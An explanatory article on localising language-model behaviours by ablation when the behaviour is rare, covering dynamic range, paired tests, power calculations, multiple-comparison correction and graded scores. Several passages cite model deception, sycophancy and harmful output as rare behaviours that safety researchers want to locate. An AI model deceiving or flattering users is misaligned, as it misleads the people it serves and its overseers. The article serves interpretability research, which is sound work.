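# Localising a behaviour in a language model by ablation when the behaviour is weak

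## What an ablation experiment measures

Ablation is a way to find which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher disables one part, runs the network again on the same inputs, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Ablation of language models is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. The method works best when the intact model shows the behaviour nearly every time. Some of the behaviours that safety researchers most want to locate are rare or faint, so disabling a part that contributes to them can change the measurement too little to notice.

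### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Both read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their results back into it. Attention heads move information between token positions. MLP blocks work on each position separately. They often transform features and retrieve facts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. Rescaling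 turns the logits into probabilities.

Every part adds to the stream, so its final state is the sum of the original token embeddings and the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. A researcher can remove one term from that sum, but later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input. Removing a term in layer 3 therefore changes the input to layer 4 and every layer above it, and the measured effect includes all of the resulting changes.

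### One experiment, step by step

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gives a small worked example using GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all, and is tiny by present standards.

Huang generated 200 prompts, each made of four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, so that the correct continuation is the fourth word. Huang used half of the prompts to select heads and the other half to test them. The intact model ranked the correct word first on 99.5% of the prompts and gave it an average log-probability of −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Huang then set the output of each of the 144 heads to zero, one at a time, reran the same prompts, and ranked the heads by how far the log-probability fell from this baseline. On the test prompts, ablating one of the top five heads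 lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability of the correct word by about a third.

The disabling step can go wrong without anyone noticing. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of a layer's heads through a single matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Code that zeroes a slice of the output after this mixing removes part of every head's output instead of one head's entire output. Huang found this error in an existing piece of ablation code and compared it with a correct version. The head effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top-five lists had no heads in common.

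Researchers also have to choose what to substitute for the component's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt.

Zero is the easiest replacement value to use, but it is also the hardest to justify. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is arbitrary and that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a constant. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Setting a head's output to zero may also put the model in a state that never arose in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state itself. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts and removes what varies.

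Resample ablation, which replaces a component's activations with those from another prompt, is narrower still. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while inserting them from the Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that handle the language. Zeroing a component would disturb both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the two-prompt methods in most situations, but those need a second prompt that differs from the first in the relevant respect and little else. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, lists zero ablation as the option when no such pair exists. The same component can look important under one kind of ablation and unimportant under another.

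### Necessity, sufficiency and circuits

An ablation tests whether a part is necessary for a behaviour. If removing the part harms the behaviour, the model needed that part, at least on those prompts. A part is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour by itself. To test this, a researcher runs the model on a prompt where it does not show the behaviour, inserts the part's output from a run where it did, and checks whether the behaviour appears.

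Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the necessity and sufficiency tests can identify different components, and they use a toy example to show why. Suppose a component C produces the behaviour only when A and B are both working. Ablating either A or B destroys the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both. Restoring only one of them does not bring the behaviour back, because the other is still broken, so the sufficiency test finds neither. Now suppose that C needs only one of the two. Restoring either brings the behaviour back, but ablating one has no effect as long as the other is intact. A researcher who ablated the components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters.

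A stricter test of sufficiency, which underlies the notion of a circuit, keeps a chosen set of parts and ablates everything else. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give the usual definition of a circuit as the minimal subgraph of the model's computation that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a given task. The nodes are components such as heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the flows of information between them. The subgraph is faithful if the behaviour survives when everything outside it is corrupted. Researchers differ over how much of this definition a set of components must satisfy to be called a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda, for instance, note that in much of the literature, researchers do not claim to have found the smallest set.

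The historical example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues analysed. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". To solve the task, it is enough to list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Across 100,000 such prompts, the intact model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits (the logit difference) was 3.56.

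Wang and colleagues traced this performance to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function. When they mean-ablated every other head and left the MLP blocks alone, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its original value, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

When they ablated all of the "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. Two other heads worked against the correct answer, so ablating them raised the logit difference. The researchers also checked whether the circuit and the full model still matched after losing the same heads. The two matched for most choices of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets that left them as much as 3.09 apart, nearly all of the original logit difference. So although the circuit was faithful by their measure,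 it failed their strictest test of completeness.

A baseline rate depends on the prompts and the scoring method, so GPT-2 small has no single baseline for this task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports 92% when the model has to generate the name itself. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own set of prompts. The 99.3% figure comes from an easier test, which only compares the scores of two names.

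### Floors, ceilings and dynamic range

A bathroom scale that shows whole kilograms up to 150 reads 0 with a letter on it. It still reads 0 after a page is removed from the envelope, although the letter is now lighter. This is a floor effect, because the reading is already at its lowest value and can't show a reduction. If two adults with a combined weight of 180 kg stand on the scale, it reads 150, and it still reads 150 after one of them puts down a 10 kg bag. This is a ceiling effect, because the weight is still above the highest value the scale can show. The dynamic range is the largest loss that the scale could show, which is the difference between the baseline reading and the reading with nothing on the scale. It is 20 kg for a 20 kg suitcase and zero for the letter.

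Huang's experiments show two ways that accuracy can miss the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 small got 0.0% right on addition problems with numbers up to 20, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5% right. A severe ablation would lower that score, but a milder one could greatly reduce the model's confidence in the right word without changing the score, as long as the word still ranked first.

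A model that has lost the behaviour can still score above zero by guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing gives 25% accuracy on average, so ablation can lower a 30% baseline by only five percentage points before it reaches chance.

Dynamic range also enters the arithmetic by which researchers score circuits. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully ablated score) / (intact score − fully ablated score)

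The denominator of faithfulness is the dynamic range. On the indirect-object task, the range would be 3.56 if full ablation brought the logit difference to zero. An error of 0.02 in the circuit's score would then shift its faithfulness by about half a percentage point. With a range of 0.05, the same error would shift it by 40 points, and we could learn very little about the circuit from the ratio.

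### When the behaviour is rare

Interpretability researchers have mostly avoided this problem by choosing tasks that their models can do. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally perform a task well for a mechanistic analysis to mean much. By that standard, GPT-2 small is suitable for studying indirect object identification but not their multiple-choice questions, where it scores 6%. Tigges and colleagues, who tracked circuits during training, likewise regard circuits from early checkpoints as generally not meaningful because the model still does the task badly.

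Safety research cannot always follow the rule. Barez and colleagues list detecting hidden intentions, such as deception, among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed, but a model may deceive on only a minority of the prompts a researcher can write. Suppose a model deceives in 3% of runs, or about six times in 200. An ablation that halved the rate would leave about three cases, but the intact model would produce three or fewer by chance about one time in seven. On Huang's copying task, an ablation that halved the success rate would reduce the number of correct answers from 199 to about 100, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

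The copying task and the indirect-object task each depend on a single token, which a program can check. Deception is rarer, but it may also unfold over a long answer, and someone has to judge whether it occurred. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods of finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviours spread over many tokens remain hard to analyse.

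Suppose a researcher ablates each layer of a model in turn, and ablating a few of the layers, or none, seems to reduce a rare behaviour. What the researcher can claim depends on whether the experiment could have detected a reduction, and on whether ablating the layers with the largest effects reduced the behaviour more than ablating randomly chosen layers would have. The answers determine whether the researcher can say that these layers form a circuit, that they are involved in the behaviour, or only that the attempt to localise it failed.

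## How strong the baseline must be: the statistics of detecting a reduction

Before ablating anything, a researcher can calculate how large a reduction the experiment could detect. The calculation depends on the baseline rate, the measurement's false-positive rate, the number of prompts, and the number of components to be tested. Suppose a 32-layer model shows an unwanted behaviour on 12 of 200 prompts, a baseline rate of 6%. The researcher wants to ablate each layer in turn and see which ablations reduce the count.

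### The largest possible drop

No ablation can lower a rate by more than the dynamic range. If the floor, the rate recorded when the behaviour is absent, is zero, the count can fall by at most 12 prompts. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *Phantom Gains*, a study of models that train on their own answers. They had predicted that a model would lose more of its existing abilities where its training answers were less reliable. On 60 competition mathematics problems, only 26–30% of those answers were right, yet they measured no loss. The model had initially solved only eight of the 60, so the smallest loss they could have recorded was one in eight, or 12.5%. On an easier set, where the model had initially solved far more problems, they measured a loss of 1.2%.

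The floor is often above zero. On a multiple-choice test it is the score from guessing, but on free text it depends on the grader, which is often another language model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the standard relation between what a grader records and what is true, where sensitivity is the share of real occurrences that the grader flags and specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes:

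recorded rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

When the true rate is zero, the recorded rate equals the grader's false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for an AI judge that decided whether two peer reviews made the same criticism. A grader with those error rates would flag about 3.2% of answers, or six in 200, from a model that never showed the behaviour. A recorded baseline of 6% would then mean a true rate of about 3.3%, and roughly half of the 12 flagged answers would be false alarms. Ablation could lower the recorded rate by at most 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.

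### One layer, 200 pairs

Suppose for now that the grader is perfect and that decoding is deterministic, so the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. The researcher ablates one layer and reruns the same 200 prompts. Each prompt now has one result from the intact model and one from the ablated model, and only the prompts whose result changed bear on whether the behaviour became rarer. If the ablation had no systematic effect, the behaviour would be as likely to have appeared as disappeared in each of these prompts. The exact sign test, which is the same as the exact McNemar test for yes-or-no pairs, gives the p-value, which is the probability under that assumption of a split between appearances and disappearances at least as lopsided as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

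With *k* disappearances and no new appearances, p = 2 × 0.5^*k*. The factor of two accounts for the equally lopsided opposite result, *k* appearances and no disappearances. Five disappearances give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031, so the ablation has to remove at least half of the behaviour for the result to be significant.

The pairing makes the test much more sensitive here. If the researcher compared 12 of 200 with 6 of 200 as two separate samples, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.23. But pairing cannot make up for too few occurrences. Suppose the behaviour occurs on 3 of 50 prompts before an ablation and 0 of 50 after it. If the ablation had no effect, the chance that all three occurrences would fall in the intact model's half of the 100 runs is 19,600/161,700, or 0.121, and doubling it gives a two-sided Fisher p of about 0.24. The sign test gives 0.25, so neither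 result is significant even though the behaviour disappeared. In the unpaired comparison, a 50-prompt experiment needs at least six occurrences in the intact model, a 12% baseline, before even complete removal is significant (p = 0.027).

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too cautious in small samples. They prefer a "mid-p" version, which gives half weight to the probability of the observed split. When there are no new appearances, this halves the p-value and lowers the number of disappearances needed only from six to five.

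The assumption of no new appearances needs checking, because even deterministic decoding can give different outputs on repeated runs. Xu and colleagues ran an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, twice on 200 mathematics problems with the sampling temperature at zero. Fifteen verdicts changed, nine from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most of the instability came from batching. A server that processes many requests together adds numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changes from 16 to 4.

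A single new appearance raises the threshold for significance from six disappearances to eight (p = 0.039). A rare behaviour may flip between runs less often than answers to mathematics problems if most prompts are nowhere near triggering it. The researcher can easily check this by running the intact model twice and counting the flips.

Keeping only the 12 prompts on which the behaviour occurred would be a mistake, because every random flip among them would be a disappearance, and the new appearances that should balance these would be among the 188 discarded prompts. Mueller and colleagues use a similar filter in part of their benchmark, dropping every example that the model gets wrong, but this does little harm on tasks that the model nearly always gets right.

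### Correcting for 32 layers

The researcher is testing 32 layers. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81% even if no layer matters. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32 = 0.0016.

After correction, an ablation that removes the behaviour from ten of the 12 prompts, an 83% reduction, is not significant (p = 0.0020), but removal from eleven is (p = 0.0010). If the behaviour also appears on one new prompt, even removal from all 12 is not significant (p = 0.0034). The experiment can therefore detect a single layer's effect only if ablating that layer removes the behaviour almost completely and the decoding is perfectly stable.

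Holm's procedure is a less strict alternative. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on until one fails. This never helps the layer with the smallest p-value, and here a layer with ten disappearances would pass only after seven other layers had passed. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, combines Holm's procedure with the exact McNemar test, which seems a sensible default for ablation sweeps as well.

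Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the sample size needed to detect a given effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, made 666 pairwise comparisons of models with 100 paired observations in each. The correction raised the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

Picking the best layer from a sweep and quoting its uncorrected p-value is a common source of false leads. The p-value needs no correction if the researcher names one layer before seeing any data.

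### How many prompts a halving takes

A test's power is the probability that a real effect would produce a result that meets the significance thresholds above. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Suppose ablating a layer has a 50% chance of removing the behaviour on each of the 12 prompts, independently, and never causes a new appearance. The probability of at least six disappearances is 61%, but the probability of at least eleven, the number needed under the Bonferroni correction, is 0.3%. A sweep with that correction would therefore almost never detect a layer whose ablation halves the behaviour.

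More prompts are the obvious cure, and a standard formula gives the number. For two separate samples with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts in each arm (intact and ablated) is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, and the square of their sum is 7.85. For a fall from 60% to 30%, the bracket is 0.45 and the denominator is 0.09, so n is about 40. For a fall from 6% to 3%, the bracket is 0.0855 and the denominator is 0.0009, so n is about 750, or 19 times as many prompts to detect the same halving of the rate.

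| Baseline rate | Rate after halving | Prompts per arm, one test | Prompts per arm, corrected for 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 40 | 80 |
| 30% | 15% | 120 | 240 |
| 6% | 3% | 750 | 1,520 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 9,540 |

For low rates, the formula reduces to about 47 divided by the baseline rate, so the intact model must show the behaviour about 47 times before a halving is reliably detectable.

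The figure for a 1% baseline also appears in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which analyses tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur calculates that detecting a halving of a 1% harm rate takes 4,670 prompts per arm, or 3,679 with a one-sided test, which looks only for a decrease. Kaur also uses simulation to estimate the power of eight public test suites. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had a 22.6% chance of detecting the halving, and the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, had a 59.3% chance. These suites compare one model with another, but the arithmetic is the same when the second model is an ablated copy of the first. The problem is, if anything, worse in an ablation sweep, because the comparison is repeated for every layer.

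Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed. If ablation halves the behaviour's rate and causes no new appearances, 15 occurrences in the intact model give an 85% chance of at least six disappearances. At a 6% rate, getting 15 occurrences takes about 250 prompts. Reaching the corrected threshold of eleven disappearances with at least 80% power takes 26 occurrences, or about 430 prompts. These are best-case figures, and any random flips increase the number of prompts needed.

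The sample size needed to detect a reduction depends on the floor, the rate expected once the behaviour is gone, as well as on the baseline. A model that scores 30% on a four-option test would fall to 25%, the rate for guessing, if it lost the ability completely, and detecting that drop takes about 1,250 questions per arm. Detecting a fall from 6% to zero in a behaviour measured on free-text prompts takes only about 120 prompts per arm, despite the lower baseline.

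### The minimum detectable effect

A researcher can also fix the number of prompts and use the same calculation to find the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest reduction that the experiment would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%.

With 12 occurrences in 200 paired prompts, and no new ones under ablation, the smallest reduction detectable with 80% power is 58% in a single test and 93% after correcting for 32 layers. Without pairing, the single-test figure rises to about 84%, and the corrected test would not reach 80% power even if ablation removed the behaviour completely. If such a sweep finds nothing, probably no single layer accounts for nearly all of the behaviour, but one could still account for half of it.

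*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, handles such a case well. In one comparison, the difference was 27.6 percentage points, but the minimum detectable effect was 34.9. The paper reports the estimate with its interval, without calling it a finding, and concludes that an effect of that size "can neither be shown nor ruled out".

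Interpretability papers with weak baselines would benefit from the same habit. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) comes close to it by attributing one failed ablation to a baseline of 3.5%, which left little room for a reduction. Under the formula, detecting a halving from that baseline takes about 1,300 prompts per arm.

Standardised effect sizes can hide how hard it is to detect a reduction in a rare behaviour. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) set its sample size before data collection, choosing 138 trials per condition to give 80% power to detect an effect size of 0.3, which is conventionally "small-to-medium". A fall from 60% to 45% has that effect size, but so does a fall from 6% to just under 1%. A sample large enough to detect a one-quarter reduction in a common behaviour may therefore miss any reduction in a rare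 one unless the behaviour nearly disappears. It is safer to state the minimum detectable effect in percentage points or as a fraction of the baseline.

### When the count falls to zero

Suppose an ablation brings the count to 0 of 200. The model may still show the behaviour at a low rate and have produced no occurrences by chance. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

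If the behaviour appears on 0 of 200 prompts after ablation, the upper bound on its true rate is 1.5%, a quarter of the original rate. For 0 of 50 the bound is 5.8%, so even the best possible result from the 50-prompt experiment would barely rule out the 6% baseline. The baseline is also an estimate, and 12 of 200 is compatible with true rates from about 3.5% to 10.2%.

Bounding one rate takes far fewer prompts than detecting a difference between two. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful outputs are enough to exclude a 1% harm rate at the 5% level, whereas detecting a halving of that rate takes 4,670 prompts per arm. A large run with no harmful outputs after an ablation can therefore bound the ablated model's harm rate, even when the experiment has little power to compare that model with the intact one.

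The bound also assumes that the grader detects every occurrence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present in a deployed system, and argues that a 0% rate from such a judge cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels. If labels showed that a grader caught one occurrence in five, the bound after 0 of 200 would rise from 1.5% to 7.5%.

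### Repeated samples from one prompt

Sampling more answers is faster than writing new prompts, so a researcher with 200 prompts might set the temperature above zero, draw ten answers to each, and report 2,000 trials. The formulas above assume independent trials, but these are not independent, because a prompt that triggers the behaviour once is more likely than the others to trigger it again. In the extreme case, 120 occurrences in 2,000 answers could all come from 12 prompts that trigger the behaviour in all ten of their answers.

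The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between samples from the same prompt. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten samples per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 2,000 answers from 200 prompts have an effective sample size of about 364. Drawing more answers from the same prompts would add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 200/0.5 = 400.

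*Code-Anchored Review Feedback* ran each task 13 times, and the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. With a design effect of 12.4, the 13 runs of a task gave hardly more information than a single run.

Xu and colleagues show how this can produce a false finding. They tested whether self-training made a model refuse fewer harmful requests, using 50 prompts with four samples each. The design effect was between 1.8 and 2.8, so their 200 answers carried only as much information as 71 to 111 independent ones. The smallest change they could detect was about 11 percentage points, roughly the size of the change they were looking for. They ran the same test three times on the same stored models, and for one training method the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the second change was significant, so someone who ran the test once might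 have reported an effect that the other two runs didn't reproduce.

Repeated sampling is still useful because it gives a better estimate of how often each prompt triggers the behaviour. The analysis should then treat the prompt as the unit, for example by comparing each prompt's average before and after the ablation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, keeping all the variants of a question together. It also cites Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

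### Why normalised scores become unstable

Researchers often want to compare ablations across behaviours with different baselines, so they divide by the dynamic range, as the faithfulness ratio does for circuits:

normalised score = (ablated − absent) / (baseline − absent)

The score is the fraction of the behaviour that survives ablation, with 1 for no change and 0 for complete removal. It can equal the true fraction even if the grader misses many occurrences. Subtracting the grader's false-positive rate from a recorded rate leaves (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate, and the factor in brackets cancels when the researcher divides the corrected rate with ablation by the corrected rate without it. This requires the grader to have the same error rates on both sets of answers, which is doubtful when the ablation also garbles the text.

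As with faithfulness, a small dynamic range magnifies the score's sampling error. Suppose an ablation halves the behaviour, and we measure it on separate samples of 200 prompts with and without the ablation. At a baseline of 60% and a floor of zero, the score is 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.62. At a baseline of 6%, the score is still 0.5, but the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.98. If both conditions used the same prompts, and the ablation never produced the behaviour on a prompt where it had been absent, the interval would narrow to between 0.25 and 0.75, which is still wide.

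If the grader also has the 3.2% false-positive rate from earlier, the denominator shrinks to 2.8 percentage points, and the unpaired interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7. The data are then compatible with complete removal, with no effect, and with an ablation that makes the behaviour more common. In about 4% of such experiments, the recorded baseline would fall below the floor by chance, making the denominator negative and giving the score the wrong sign.

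The same difficulty arises in correcting for AI graders' errors, where the usual estimate of a true rate is also a difference divided by a difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is small, the correction becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply.

A strong baseline makes even unusual scores interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 15 additional prompts on which the intact model gave the target word a probability of at least 80%. Some of its circuits can score above 1, meaning that the circuit alone does better than the full model. The paper attributes this to the neurons outside the circuit, which on balance suppressed the target word. With a 6% baseline and 200 prompts, noise alone could explain a score of 1.2. Researchers should report the raw counts beside any normalised score, and should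 omit the score when the interval around the dynamic range includes zero.

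## Two remedies for a weak baseline: graded scores and stronger elicitation

In a sweep of 32 layers, detecting that an ablation has halved a behaviour that occurs 6% of the time can take about 1,500 prompts per arm, and few researchers have that many good prompts. Two remedies require fewer. A researcher can replace the yes-or-no count with a graded measure, which can still fall when the count is already zero, or make the intact model show the behaviour more often before ablating anything. However, a graded measure may change when the behaviour does not, and a model pushed into a behaviour may produce it differently from a model that does it unprompted.

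### What a graded score picks up

Huang scored GPT-2 small in two ways on 200 copying prompts and 200 addition problems, then repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with six layers.

| Model | Task | Accuracy (95% interval) | Mean log-probability of the correct answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Addition | 0.0% | −7.44 (−7.53 to −7.35) |
| GPT-2 small | Copying | 99.5% (98.5% to 100%) | −0.83 (−0.90 to −0.76) |
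| DistilGPT2 | Addition | 0.0% | −7.38 (−7.50 to −7.25) |
| DistilGPT2 | Copying | 90.0% (85.5% to 94.0%) | −0.96 (−1.07 to −0.85) |

The log-probabilities are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7, and −7.44 nats is about one chance in 1,700. Huang used teacher forcing to score answers that the model never gives. In teacher forcing, a program feeds the model the correct answer token by token, reads the probability the model assigned to each token, and adds the logarithms.

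On addition, accuracy is already at its floor, but the log-probability of the correct sum can still fall. Ablating the five heads whose ablation damaged copying most also lowered this log-probability by about 0.27 nats on average, which cuts the probability of the correct sum by roughly a quarter. The narrow intervals in the table show how sensitive the graded score is. If the ablated runs vary about as much as the intact ones, 200 prompts per arm are enough to detect a fall of 0.18 nats with 80% power, even without pairing.

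On a copying task, accuracy does not change when the model loses confidence in the right word but still ranks it first. For example, if the right word has a probability of 44% and the runner-up has 10%, the right word can fall to 15% and still count as correct. On another prompt, where the probabilities are 21% and 20%, a tiny disturbance that swaps the two words counts as a complete failure.

Accuracy is sometimes more sensitive than a graded score. In the table, the two models' copying accuracies differ clearly, while the intervals for their log-probabilities overlap. Accuracy works well when many prompts are near the point where the top word changes, but badly when it is at 0% or 100%.

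*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a model takes a shortcut by relying on the names in its input. Mean-ablating one head at a time never changed the rate of the shortcut by more than 8.8 percentage points, or seven of 80 items. Even if the shortcut had disappeared in all seven changes, the p-value would be 0.016, which would not be significant after correction for the 16 heads of a single layer. On the graded measure, a gap between logits, 21 heads caused a shift of more than one logit. The ten heads with the largest effects accounted for only 29% of the total positive effect, so the shortcut was spread widely. With only the rate, a researcher could not have distinguished the many small changes from noise.

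### Probability, log-probability or logit difference

The common graded measures all come from the same logits. The log-probability of the target token is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary. The logit difference is the target's logit minus the logit of one chosen rival token. It equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels.

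The table below shows how differently the measures change when an ablation lowers the target token's logit by one and leaves every other logit unchanged.

| Starting probability | Fall in probability (percentage points) | Fall in log-probability (nats) | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6% | 3.7 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 50% | 23.1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 99% | 1.7 | 0.02 | 1 |

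Probability is the least suitable score for a weak behaviour, because the same drop in logit lowers the probability hundreds of times less at 0.1% than at 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda note that increasing a logit by 2 can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also warn that log-probability saturates once the target is the model's top guess. This affects strong behaviours, but at 6% or below log-probability changes almost one for one with the logit.

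Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a floor effect when measuring probability on the indirect-object task. GPT-2 small has two heads that push against the correct name in this task. Zhang and Nanda changed the sentence so that the model no longer favoured the original name, then restored one head's output at a time from the unchanged sentence and looked for heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The original name had an average probability of 0.03 in the changed sentence, so no head could lower it by more than that. Detection required a fall of 0.027, so the test missed one of the two opposing heads, which lowered the probability by 0.022.

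A stronger change replaced all the names with unrelated ones. The probability of the original name then started at 0.0005, and the test using probability missed both heads, but logit difference still detected them. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend logit difference and advise against probability. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they only tested restoring activations, not removing them.

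Logit difference also has the advantage of ignoring components that help both answers equally. A head that raises the logits of all names helps the model write "Mary" but doesn't help it choose Mary over John. Log-probability would still count that head. The drawbacks of logit difference are that the researcher needs a sensible rival answer, and that the score can fall because the rival's logit rose while the target's stayed the same. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when the results conflict.

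Later work has mostly kept logit difference. Because two tokens may not capture everything an intervention does, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, tested logit difference against a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities over the entire vocabulary. The results differed only marginally. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly found that KL divergence and a measure of internal similarity picked out nearly the same heads and neurons on one task in Llama-3.1-8B. Neither comparison targeted a behaviour near its floor, where Zhang and Nanda found that the measures disagreed.

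For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measured the change in the correct option's logit relative to the average change over all four options, because some components favour the correct option by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

### Graded scores for behaviours longer than one word

Comparing the model's preference for one token over another rarely captures deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the researcher has to build a score. One way is to turn the behaviour into a multiple-choice question. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a numerical estimate towards it. The study first measured how far the anchor moved the model's average answer across different orders of the options. It then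 used the logit difference between the correct option and the option that matched the anchor to look for the components responsible. This order is worth copying because a researcher who finds a weak shift at the first step can stop before sweeping any layers.

If several words express the same behaviour, the researcher can add up their probabilities. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) did this with one set of words for each reading of an idiom. When an answer had several tokens, *Beyond Patching* (2026) scored only the first, as the original versions of its tasks did. Scoring only the first token is reasonable for the name of a country but risky for refusals, because "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to help".

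For free text, a grader can give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, asked a judge model for alignment and coherence scores from 0 to 100. It averaged each score over the judge's 20 most likely tokens, weighted by probability, so that the result could reflect small changes in the judge's scoring. The matching yes-or-no measure counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If an answer's alignment score rose from 10 to 28, the graded measure would change but the yes-or-no measure would not.

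A mean score on such a scale can fall either because a few answers became terrible or because nearly all of them became slightly worse. An ablation that reverses the slight, widespread decline may do nothing about the few terrible answers.

### When the score falls and the behaviour does not

Ablation can shift the log-probability of an answer that the model never gives without reducing any behaviour. On Huang's addition problems, ablating a copying head lowered the probability of the correct sum from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 2,200, but GPT-2 small got the sums wrong both before and after. Because the model can't add, the drop shows that the head affects the logits on these prompts, but not that it helps with addition.

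How much a shift in probability matters depends on how the model selects tokens. If it always outputs the top-scoring token, a token at 6% will almost never appear, and halving its probability makes no difference visible to a user. If it samples at a temperature of one, the probability of a single-token answer is the rate at which the model gives that answer, so a fall from 6% to 3% means it gives the answer half as often. The researcher can compute this rate from one forward pass per prompt, without sampling noise.

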